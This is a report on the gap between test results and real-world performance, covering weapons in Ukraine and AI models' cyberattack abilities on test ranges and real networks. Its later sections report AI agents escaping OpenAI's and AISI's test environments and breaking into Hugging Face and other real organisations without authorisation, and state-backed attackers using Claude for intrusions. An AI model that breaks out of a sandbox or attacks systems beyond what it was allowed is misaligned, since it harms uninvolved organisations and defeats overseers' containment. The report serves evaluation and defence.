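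GAO's recent criticism is mainly about the timing of testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the Pentagon's policies for most weapon spending do not fully require four practices that leading companies use: involving testers from the start of planning, testing in repeated rounds, giving testers the same detailed computer models as the designers, and getting users' opinions throughout. Programmes often blame testing for delays, but GAO argues that tests usually expose promises that were unrealistic from the start. A new major weapon now takes about 12 years on average to deliver its first capability. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

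A fault that appears just before production begins, as the Sparrow's unreliable electronics might have, is expensive to fix and tempting to excuse. But if testers are involved earlier and help shape a programme, they may find it harder to fail it. GAO's recommendations leave the final operational test in place.

In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office that oversees that test to cut staff and drop any work that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reported that the remaining staff had to cover 173 programmes, some in fields they did not know, and lost access to some test data for about two months after a support contract stopped. Staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with unrecorded shortcomings. They also worried that the armed services might move programmes onto a faster purchasing route to avoid some operational and live-fire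 tests.

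## Missiles, glide bombs and drones in Ukraine since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both sides used new weapons against opponents with modern air defences and radio jammers. Two much-advertised Russian missiles did less than Western officials had feared, while a cheap kit that turns old bombs into glide bombs did more. American guided shells were accurate until Russia jammed the satellite signals that guided them. Small drones usually miss, but they cause much of the damage at the front.

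### Four Russian weapons

Tracy, a weapons researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the results of four long-range weapons that Russia first fired in this war with the earlier expectations of officials, scholars and analysts, mostly in NATO countries. Tracy chose the weapons by type, so the sample does not favour failures or successes. The comparison uses no trial results, so it cannot give a degradation factor.

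| Weapon | Expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kinzhal, an air-launched missile | No defence could stop it | Ukraine reportedly succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts to intercept it |
| Tsirkon, a cruise missile | Harder to stop than the Kinzhal | Ukraine reportedly intercepted slightly over a third by the end of 2024 |
| Oreshnik, a ballistic missile | None, then alarm after the first launch | Little damage |
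| UMPK, a kit that makes bombs glide | A crude stopgap | Very hard to stop, and a help to Russian advances |

### Kinzhal and Tsirkon

The Kinzhal and the Tsirkon both fly at hypersonic speed, more than five times the speed of sound. Most long-range ballistic missiles do too, so weapons specialists usually reserve the term "hypersonic" for missiles that use lift to stay in the atmosphere and can turn there. The Tsirkon, which has an air-breathing engine, clearly qualifies, but specialists dispute whether the Kinzhal, a modified version of Russia's ordinary Iskander ballistic missile, does.

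In 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told the Senate, "There is no defense against hypersonic." Russia first fired its hypersonic Kinzhal missiles in March 2022, at two supply depots that older missiles could have hit just as well. President Biden said the Kinzhal had the same warhead as any other missile but was almost impossible to stop. On 4 May 2023 a Patriot battery intercepted one over Kyiv, and 12 days later Ukraine intercepted a volley of six. The early interceptions used a type of interceptor that dated from the late 1990s.

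Many commentators then decided that the Kinzhal had never been a true hypersonic weapon, and kept their high expectations for the Tsirkon. Russia probably first used the Tsirkon against Kyiv in February 2024. It slows down as it dives through the dense air near its target, which gives air defences a chance to intercept it.

Tracy's interception rates for the two missiles come from a single press report of November 2024 and have different denominators. The Kinzhal rate is a share of Ukraine's interception attempts, while the Tsirkon rate is a share of all those fired. If some Kinzhals flew to places where nobody could shoot at them, Ukraine stopped less than a quarter of all the Kinzhals fired. The Tsirkon numbers are also small. *Nearly 45,000 Shaheds and more than 500 Iskanders* (2026), published by the Ukrainian military's news agency, ArmyInform, reports 11 shot down in four years. All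 these counts come from the defenders, who have the same reason to claim successes as the US Army had with Patriot in 1991.

*Iskander*, a 2025 article from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, shows why an average interception rate can mislead. Between September 2022 and 24 October 2025 Russia fired 939 Iskanders and Kinzhals, and Ukraine intercepted 227, or 24%. The average attack had nearly three missiles, so if every missile had faced the same 24% risk of interception, fewer than 76% of attacks would have lost none. But 273 of the 345 attacks, or 79%, lost none, while in 18 attacks Ukraine stopped all or most of the missiles. Much of this pattern is probably due to geography, because Ukraine had about six Patriot batteries and towns without one had little that could stop these missiles.

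The rate also changed from month to month. The 2026 figures below come from counts by the analyst Marcus Welsch for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation.

| Period | Ballistic missiles intercepted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16% (20 of 128) | RUSI |
| June to September 2025 | 37% (67 of 179) | RUSI |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | 18% (14 of 78) | RUSI |
| January 2026 | Nearly 40% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
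| February 2026 | 30% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| April 2026 | 17% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| June 2026 | 41% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |

By July 2026 the rate was back to 28%, according to Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*.

Russia caused some of these falls by changing its missiles. The Independent's *Russia ‘using deadly new missile upgrade’* (2025) cites Ukrainian air force data in which the interception rate fell from 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September, after Iskanders and Kinzhals began to dive steeply at the end of their flight. A missile's turning force grows with the square of its speed, so a faster dive allows sharper turns. RUSI thought this explanation plausible but not certain, because the newest Patriot interceptor had already been effective against faster targets in tests. Its other main candidate was better decoys. The fall in April 2026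 probably happened because the war with Iran had used up many of the interceptors that Ukraine needed.

### Oreshnik

Nobody had expectations of the Oreshnik missile before Russia fired one at a factory in Dnipro on 21 November 2024. A 1987 treaty had kept American and Russian missiles of its range out of service until 2019. Ukrainian officials at first thought it was an intercontinental missile, and President Putin said nothing could counter it.

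Russia fired a second Oreshnik at the Lviv region on 9 January 2026 and a third at Bila Tserkva, south of Kyiv, on 24 May, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia carries out massive attack on Kyiv region, including Oreshnik missile strike* (2026). The total was still three in September, when Mukhina (2026), in *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*, reported a Russian lawmaker's threat of a fourth.

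The missile at Bila Tserkva released 36 warheads filled with concrete. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s $30m terror missile keeps missing* (2026) puts its price at about $30 million. Kyiv Independent reporters who visited the site found a handful of wrecked storage units, one full of car parts. The warheads had broken through to the underground levels but left no real crater, and most of the site was untouched. The Insider, an investigative news site, found no evidence of substantial damage from any of the three strikes.

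Poor accuracy may be part of the reason. *Oreshnik Misses* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) describes a leaked letter suggesting that the makers cannot properly calibrate the missile's gyroscopes, which could send it tens of kilometres off course. The letter comes from an investigative group, Dallas Analytics. Even without that fault, the Oreshnik can get through Ukraine's defences, which have no way to intercept it, and still achieve little, because it must also hit a worthwhile target and destroy it with a concrete payload.

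Russia may have intended the strikes mainly as a signal, a purpose for which concrete warheads are no handicap. The military analyst Konrad Muzyka told RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, that the strikes looked more like strategic signalling than an attempt to do damage. ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, reached a similar judgement about the Bila Tserkva strike.

### The UMPK glide bomb

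The UMPK is a kit with folding wings and satellite guidance that Russian workshops bolt onto old unguided bombs. An aircraft can release the bomb about 70 kilometres from the target, out of reach of most Ukrainian air defences. When Russia began using the UMPK in early 2023, analysts said each bomb was dangerous and saw the bombs as a sign that Russia was running out of missiles.

The bomb's small size and lack of an engine made it look primitive, but they also made it hard to stop, because it is a poor radar target and gives off little heat. It is also cheap, and Russia ordered more than 70,000 kits for 2025, far more than Ukraine could have intercepted even if it had been able to track them. Analysts credit the bombs with a large part in Russia's recent advances, and NATO held an innovation contest to find a defence. Welsch reports that newer versions reach 120 to 150 kilometres and have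 hit Pavlohrad, a city some 80 kilometres behind the front.

The UMPK performed better than its reputation suggested, but nobody has shown that it hits more often in combat than it did in Russian tests. It was effective because Russia used it in large numbers and because Ukraine's defences had a gap at the distance from which aircraft released it.

### Does use make weapons seem normal?

Tracy explains all four cases by arguing that people stop calling a weapon revolutionary or obsolete once they have seen it in use, and start to class it with familiar ones. The theory borrows from sociologists who study expectations of technology. Their standard example is the air-filled bicycle tyre, which drew laughter at its first race but was soon used by every serious racer. Poison gas, by contrast, came to seem less exceptional. Before the First World War many thought no defence against it was possible,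 but by the end soldiers regarded it as comparable to high explosive. Tracy accepts that some weapons, above all nuclear ones, seem more exceptional after use.

In the Texas National Security Review interview *Beyond the Hype*, Tracy gave two reasons why the first forecasts are so extreme. Forecasters tend to remember the rare dramatic event and forget the ordinary ones, much as a commuter remembers the one late train that cost a promotion and forgets the 99 that did no harm. Experts and officials also get more attention and money for predicting a revolution than for predicting a small improvement.

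The theory fits the Kinzhal well up to 2024. Milley himself said in 2022 that he saw no "game-changing effects" from Russia's hypersonic missiles. But he said this a year before Ukraine first intercepted a Kinzhal, and NATO officials had a wartime motive to play the missile down, so such statements are weak evidence that they had changed their minds.

Later events fit Tracy's theory less well. In October 2025, more than three years after the Kinzhal's first use, a former Ukrainian official described the steep-diving Iskanders and Kinzhals as a "game-changer for Russia". Tracy could reply that an upgraded missile is a new weapon, but the theory would then need a rule for what counts as new. DW reported that after the third Oreshnik strike, President Macron called the missile's use "a form of escalation" and Chancellor Merz also condemned it. Both may have been thinking of the missile's ability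 to carry nuclear warheads. If so, they still saw the Oreshnik as more than an ordinary missile, though analysts no longer did.

The glide bomb is the hardest case to judge. One commentator whom Tracy quotes calls it Russia's most effective aerial weapon against Ukrainian troops, which suggests more than modest usefulness. The theory also concerns how people talk about weapons, and a missile can seem ordinary to everyone while its performance changes. The share of Russian ballistic missiles that got through fell from 83% to 59% between April and June 2026.

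### Jammed shells, bombs and missiles

Many guided weapons find their position from GPS or similar satellites, whose signals are very faint when they reach the ground. A jammer drowns them out with noise. A spoofer transmits false signals, so that the weapon calculates the wrong position. Most such weapons also carry an inertial system, which calculates their position from their measured movements, but its errors grow during the flight.

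The American Excalibur, a 155-millimetre artillery shell, uses both systems. In its operational test 97% of the shells worked properly, against a requirement of 90%, and DOT&E described the shell's accuracy as better than 10 metres. Two sources describe what happened in Ukraine. Isegoria's blog post *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes a March 2024 statement to Congress by Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. TurDef's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming* summarises confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post.

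| Account | Hit rate at first | Hit rate later | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patt | 70% | 6% | Six weeks |
| Ukrainian assessments | Over 50% | Under 10% | A few months |

Jamming cut the hit rate by a factor of about 12 according to Patt's figures, and by a factor of more than 5 according to the Ukrainian ones. The accounts disagree about how fast the hit rate fell but agree closely on where it ended up. Patt's general rule that a new weapon peaks for about two weeks is probably too simple. Allowing for the fact that a shell can work and still miss, the operational test was a fair guide to the shell's performance in its first weeks in Ukraine, but it gave almost no indication of how the shell would perform the following summer.

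Ukraine stopped firing Excaliburs in 2023. It also gave up the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb, a rocket-launched glide bomb, after similar trouble with jamming, according to The New York Times' *Some U.S. Weapons Stymied by Russian Jamming in Ukraine*. Ukrainian forces have since hunted the jammers, especially in Crimea, so that other guided weapons can get through.

The JDAM, an American kit that guides ordinary bombs, can lose much of its accuracy without satellite guidance. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* gives its error as 5 metres or less with GPS and up to 30 metres with inertial guidance alone. If those are the distances within which half the bombs land, the share landing within 10 metres of the target falls from 94% to 7%. A 500-pound bomb can still do damage from 30 metres away, but it is no longer suited to destroying a single dugout.

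Russian weapons also lose accuracy when their satellite signals are jammed. The commander of Ukraine's Night Watch unit, which builds and operates a jammer called Lima, said only one of 59 Kinzhal missiles launched at places Lima protected had landed on target (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem*). Lima's developers say a weapon without satellite signals drifts about 2 kilometres for every 100 it flies, and that false coordinates push it further off (Kyiv Post, *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones*). They also claim to stop more than 98% of guided bombs within Lima's zones, Interfax-Ukraine reported.

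Everyone who supplied these numbers has a stake in Lima, and the numbers cover only the places it protects. Some outside evidence supports the claim about the Kinzhal. Welsch writes that jamming made the missile miss by a wide margin and that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia has temporarily halted its production in favour of the Iskander. The claim about glide bombs has less support. Tracy found that Ukraine had little success using electronic means against them, and in summer 2026 they were still destroying buildings in the Donbas towns almost every day.

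### Small drones

Tracy leaves out small drones because they carry much less explosive than missiles and do a different job. Small drones may be the war's clearest example of a weapon analysts failed to foresee. In the interview, Tracy credits the researcher Dominika Kunertova with showing that most analysts had been thinking about large, expensive aircraft such as the American Predator.

The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with an explosive charge that a pilot steers by watching its camera feed on a screen. It costs a few hundred dollars. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, and that most of those that hit armoured vehicles did not destroy them. Yet small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.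 If each drone has a 30% chance of hitting, five drones have an 83% chance of at least one hit, provided that one jammer does not stop them all.

Drone hit rates also depend on which missions are counted. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a drone team in the Donbas, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that 43% of his unit's flights hit the intended target. When he included missions the team had turned down because of weather, faults or jamming, the figure fell to between 20 and 30%.

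An FPV drone often loses its radio link in the last few hundred metres, when it drops behind trees or comes close to a jammer on the target vehicle. AI terminal guidance is meant to cover that stretch. The pilot marks the target on the screen, and software on the drone keeps steering towards the target if the link breaks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that such autonomy raised success rates from 10–20% to 70–80%.

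That would be a fivefold gain. Terminal guidance improves only the last step of the chain and does not prevent failures caused by faulty batteries or fog. For the overall success rate to rise from 15% to 75%, at least three-quarters of all drones must survive the earlier steps, and at least four in five of those that reach the last stretch must have failed there without the guidance. That may be true of novice pilots facing heavy jamming, but it cannot be true of Jajcay's team, which already hit with 43% of its flights and could improve by a little more than a factor of two at most.

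Independent counts of flights with and without the software would show its effect, but the best recent field data mix it with other changes. Russia's new Geran-4, a long-range attack drone, can follow a target by itself after losing contact with its operator. It also flies higher than the older Geran-2 and about three times as fast. As Russia used more of these and other fast types, the share of long-range drones getting past Ukraine's defences rose from 9.9% in June 2026 to 13.2% in July. Welsch attributes the rise mainly to the faster types, and the figures don't isolate the effect of the guidance. Both armies also have drones that avoid jamming by unreeling a thin optical fibre behind them instead of using a radio link.

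Some Western drones that had tested well failed under jamming in Ukraine. The US Army had chosen a small reconnaissance drone from the American company Skydio after a competition, and hundreds of Skydio drones went to Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that Russian jamming had defeated them, and Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, admitted that the drone was not a success at the front. Skydio designed its next model with advice from Ukrainian users and gave it a radio that changes frequency when jammed. The Journal also reported, in November 2025, that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using the Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril, after some crashed or missed.

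## AI in cyberattacks, from test networks to real targets

Drone guidance software takes over one step of an attack, but AI models can now carry out every step of some attacks on computer networks. In December 2026, two models broke into a protected test network in every run they completed. The evidence from real targets is harder to interpret. Attackers have used very few of the software flaws that AI has found, but AI agents have broken into real organisations, in one case while their developer was testing them.

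### Vulnerabilities, exploits and test networks

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program or its settings that lets an outsider do something the owner didn't intend, such as read private files. An exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that takes advantage of it. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit are different skills, and an attack through a new vulnerability needs both. The attacker then usually has to gain more control over the first machine, move to others and reach something of value before anyone notices.

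Testers measure single skills with capture-the-flag tasks. They hide a short text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. To test a whole attack, they use a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines. In both cases the model works as an agent, running commands and using the results to choose its next step. Testers limit how long the model can work by capping its tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

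### Claude Mythos Preview on the ranges

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025.

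AISI's main range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps across its attempts.

In a chain this long, a small improvement at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, it would need a 96.3% chance of success per step to finish 30% of the time. With a 98.4% chance, it would finish 60% of the time.

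A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts are too few to show that this version was better. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three or fewer times in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six or more times in another quarter. There is better evidence of improvement from Cooling Tower, a second range that includes industrial control systems. The first version never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

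AISI also estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes under a tight token cap. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted, but AISI could not say by how much, because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

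The ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The attacker also started inside the network. The tank trial at Hatfield Park similarly tested whether the tank could cross obstacles without enemy fire. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the tests did not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

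The lack of alarms matters because computer attacks are easy to repeat. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. On a defended network, the first failure may alert the security team, which would then be looking for later attempts.

### Seven months ahead of trend

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, partly because GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several benchmarks and GPT-5.5's release caused no disaster. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so a model on the trend line would have reached its score in about November 2026. GPT-5.5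 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in performance. Others had used benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum score, so a gap could not appear in the results.

The index mostly measures how well models write exploits, often under conditions that make the task easier. In ExploitGym, a set of 898 real flaws, the testers gave the model a description of each flaw and switched off the standard protections that make flaws harder to exploit. The scores therefore don't measure whether a model can find a flaw or get past those protections.

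Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities published was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free use to Project Glasswing, so organisations were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw is usually easier than finding it in a whole program.

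Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. It completed 36.7% of runs on CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of long attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra completed 59%, up from 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular also tested both OpenAI models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any of the top-level challenges, which Irregular calls elite. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty grades poorly predicted what that model would find hard.

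### Ranges with defenders

Several later tests put some kind of opposition into the range.

| Test | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | None | Newer Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| MHBench, networks of 6 and 30 machines | AI defenders | Flags captured fell from 100% to 0% |
| AgentCyberRange, spreading through a network | Decoys and protective software in some networks | GPT-5.5 solved 31.7% of tasks |
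| Zero Energy | Strong settings and automatic protection, but no security team | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 attempts |

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest effect of a live opponent. The researchers ran an AI attacker against a series of networks, first without defenders and then with AI defenders that changed settings, watched for intruders and responded during the attack. The attacker's success ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders and from 0% to 55% with them. On a simulated military intelligence network, the attacker took over all 16 machines when alone and none when a defender was present. On a company network, the defender cut the number of captured machines by 45% and made the attacker three times slower.

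Some of the conditions favoured the defence. The 0% results on MHBench came from the best of three defensive arrangements, and each of those runs lasted only an hour. In one arrangement, a single AI defender had full control of every machine, which few companies would probably allow. The team included two companies with a commercial interest in the result: a security company that develops its own models and a company that sells cyber ranges.

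Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that test networks with AI defenders will stay difficult as AI improves, because attackers and defenders can use the same models. That depends on defenders having the better models and using them competently. In one of the team's runs, a smaller defending model detected the intruder ten times faster than a leading model had, but then failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

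In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems on 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks. Some of the networks had protective software or honeypots (decoy machines that expose any intruder who touches them). The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 16.1% of the tasks that involved breaking into web applications and 31.7% of those that involved spreading through a network from one captured machine.

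With hints, for example about which pages had a flaw, the first figure rose to 33.0%. Without hints, the system therefore missed about half of the web flaws that it could exploit with them. The systems also set off honeypots, left warning signs and gave different results from one run to the next. But they altered their attacks to get past protective software and found previously unknown flaws that the testers had not planted. Liu and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that such systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

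That judgement lasted about half a year. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a test network that simulates a company doing sensitive research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design, and AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

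*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. With only 12 attempts, its true success rate could be as low as about 78%. The five hours are probably the fastest run, because *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

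Zero Energy was still easier than a well-run company network in several ways. Software monitored each machine, but no person or AI responded to its alarms, so nobody looked for the intruder during those 15 hours. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models start from a better position than AISI had intended and skip an early step. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, the filters and training that make the public versions refuse such work.

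In other ways the range was harder than a real target. It had no careless users and none of the forgotten old machines that attackers often rely on. AISI noted that larger budgets, better supporting software or a person steering the model could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. AISI also ran several models against a copy of its own computer systems, with the same detection tools as the live version, and every model found flaws that AISI thought worth fixing.

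### 23,019 findings and one known attack

If attackers already used these skills widely, more of the vulnerabilities that AI finds might be turning up in attacks. The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of vulnerabilities that have been exploited against real targets. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) compared that list with 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%.

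Flaws that AI helped to find were about as likely to appear in attacks as any others. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 entries to its list, equal to 1.4% of all vulnerabilities published in that period. At that rate, 15 of the 1,061 would have been exploited, which is close to the actual number.

Garrity also followed up on the findings that Anthropic announced in May. The share that attackers have exploited depends on which total it is measured against, as it did for guided missiles.

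| Stage | Number | Share with a known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that Anthropic reported | 23,019 | 0.004% |
| Entries in its public ledger | 1,611 | 0.06% |
| Published in the CVE catalogue | 126 | 0.8% |
| Known to have been exploited | 1 | |

The CVE catalogue is the standard public list of vulnerabilities. One exploited flaw among 126 is roughly what we would expect from the general rate of 1.4%. The much smaller shares are weak evidence, because outsiders cannot check most of the 23,019 findings, and some will turn out to be harmless. Garrity complained that Anthropic had added nothing to the ledger since its launch, although more than 150 findings had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's own policy.

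Garrity concluded that AI's effect on vulnerabilities so far was "real but modest" and that people had overhyped it. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are using, so it benefits if customers believe that most flaws can wait. Its figures also show an effect of AI that has little to do with attacks. The number of published vulnerabilities rose by 45% in half a year, while newly exploited ones rose by 10%.

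### curl and Firefox

Two software projects that tried Mythos Preview reached nearly opposite opinions of it. The first was curl, a small data-transfer program that runs on a huge number of devices. Garrity (2026) writes in *The First CVE Wave* that Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The project's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged the others false alarms or bugs with no effect on security. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer, saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had.

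Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new type of flaw. Firefox developers had been working "around the clock" since February to fix what AI models found. By May, Mozilla had published about two and a half times as many vulnerabilities as in the same period of 2025. For Google's Chrome, the number was more than six times as high, though Google had not said which tools it used.

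Both accounts can be right, since they describe different software. Specialists had already checked curl more thoroughly than almost any other program, and several AI tools had searched it, leading to hundreds of fixes. Firefox is far larger and had more flaws left to find. A model's score on one program is therefore a poor guide to its score on another, much as a weapon's hit rate against a parked vehicle does little to predict its hit rate against a vehicle behind trees.

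Other Glasswing partners were closer to Mozilla's view. Palo Alto Networks claimed that Mythos Preview and similar models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The company also sells protection against the attacks that such models might make possible. Epoch AI thought the clearest practical gain was fewer false alarms, which saves people time checking reports.

### Why the counts do not measure attackers' potential

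The first reason for caution about VulnCheck's low figures is that, during the period they cover, only Anthropic's chosen partners could use Mythos Preview, and those partners had no wish to attack anyone. The exploitation rate of the partners' findings reflects how well criminals use published flaws, which was already known. It is almost no evidence of what criminals would do with the model.

Restricted access is also temporary. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and AISI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models lagged 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. AISI later found a smaller lag, but warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

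Defenders also did most of the searching. When Mozilla finds a flaw in Firefox and issues a repair, attackers can use the flaw only against people who have not updated. The exploitation rate would be low if the flaws were unimportant, but also if the repairs worked. Attackers do not announce the flaws they find with AI, so the count of 1,061 includes those flaws only if a defender also finds them with AI and takes credit.

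Publishing a flaw can help attackers too. The security researcher Naveen Sunkavally found a serious flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs, and described the discovery as "80% Claude". Attackers later exploited the flaw, and it is probably one of the 14.

Exploitation also takes time to appear in the records. Among the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, the median delay between publication and evidence of an attack was 80 days. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, 84 days before the end of June. Even a flaw that a partner published that day had only just passed the median delay by the end of June, and partners published most of theirs later.

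That median had been 120 days in 2025. The drop might mean that attackers were writing exploits faster, with or without AI, but a surge of newly published flaws would shorten the median by itself, because more of the flaws available to attack would be recent. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, compared with 196 and 194 in earlier periods, so the records show no acceleration in early attacks so far.

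### Intrusions that AI carried out

Attackers had used AI on real networks before any model finished The Last Ones. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points, and the group broke into a small number of its targets. Claude also made mistakes that would have counted as failures on a test range, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

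Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones for the first time five months later. The 2025 ranges therefore understated what that year's models could do in the field, at least with some human help. An attacker can choose weak targets and drop difficult ones, while a model on a range has to attack the network the testers built. Success against a few organisations out of thirty is also enough for a spy, but would be a poor score in a test.

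In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after getting out of an environment where OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets. It published the disclosure within days, while it was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data.

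OpenAI and two independent research firms published their own reports in August on an attack on Hugging Face by rogue AI agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents were in a test where hacking was the task, so the incident is weak evidence about how often models would attack in ordinary use. It is much stronger evidence of hacking ability, because Hugging Face was a real company with its own security staff and had not agreed to take part.

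Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, responded to it and used AI to reconstruct what the agents had done. Most test ranges had no defenders, and a test on an AISI range would have measured only whether the agents reached their goal.

Agents have also escaped from a government test. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine evaluation. The agents had open internet access, and some of their safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later said no harm had resulted.

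According to *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country in August, though this account is second-hand. The company sees the Hugging Face break-in as proof that a model can carry out a whole real-world attack. It urges the United States to invest in AI for both attack and defence, and it sells such services.

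These cases cannot be used to calculate how much AI's performance drops between test networks and real targets, because nobody has published how many networks AI agents have tried and failed to enter. Attacks that fail early often go unnoticed, and victims have reasons to keep quiet about those that succeed. The known intrusions therefore show the minimum AI can do against real targets, but not how often it succeeds. Forecasting harm from test scores also requires assumptions about attackers and their targets.

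Government agencies have acted without waiting for better data. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their ability to withstand an attack. According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), the American cyber agency CISA has said that AI agents change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. CISA now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within three days. Many of the computers that run factories and power stations cannot be updated that quickly, and Ampyx Cyber suggests that keeping them off the public internet is a surer protection.

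## AI in laboratory biology and in persuasion

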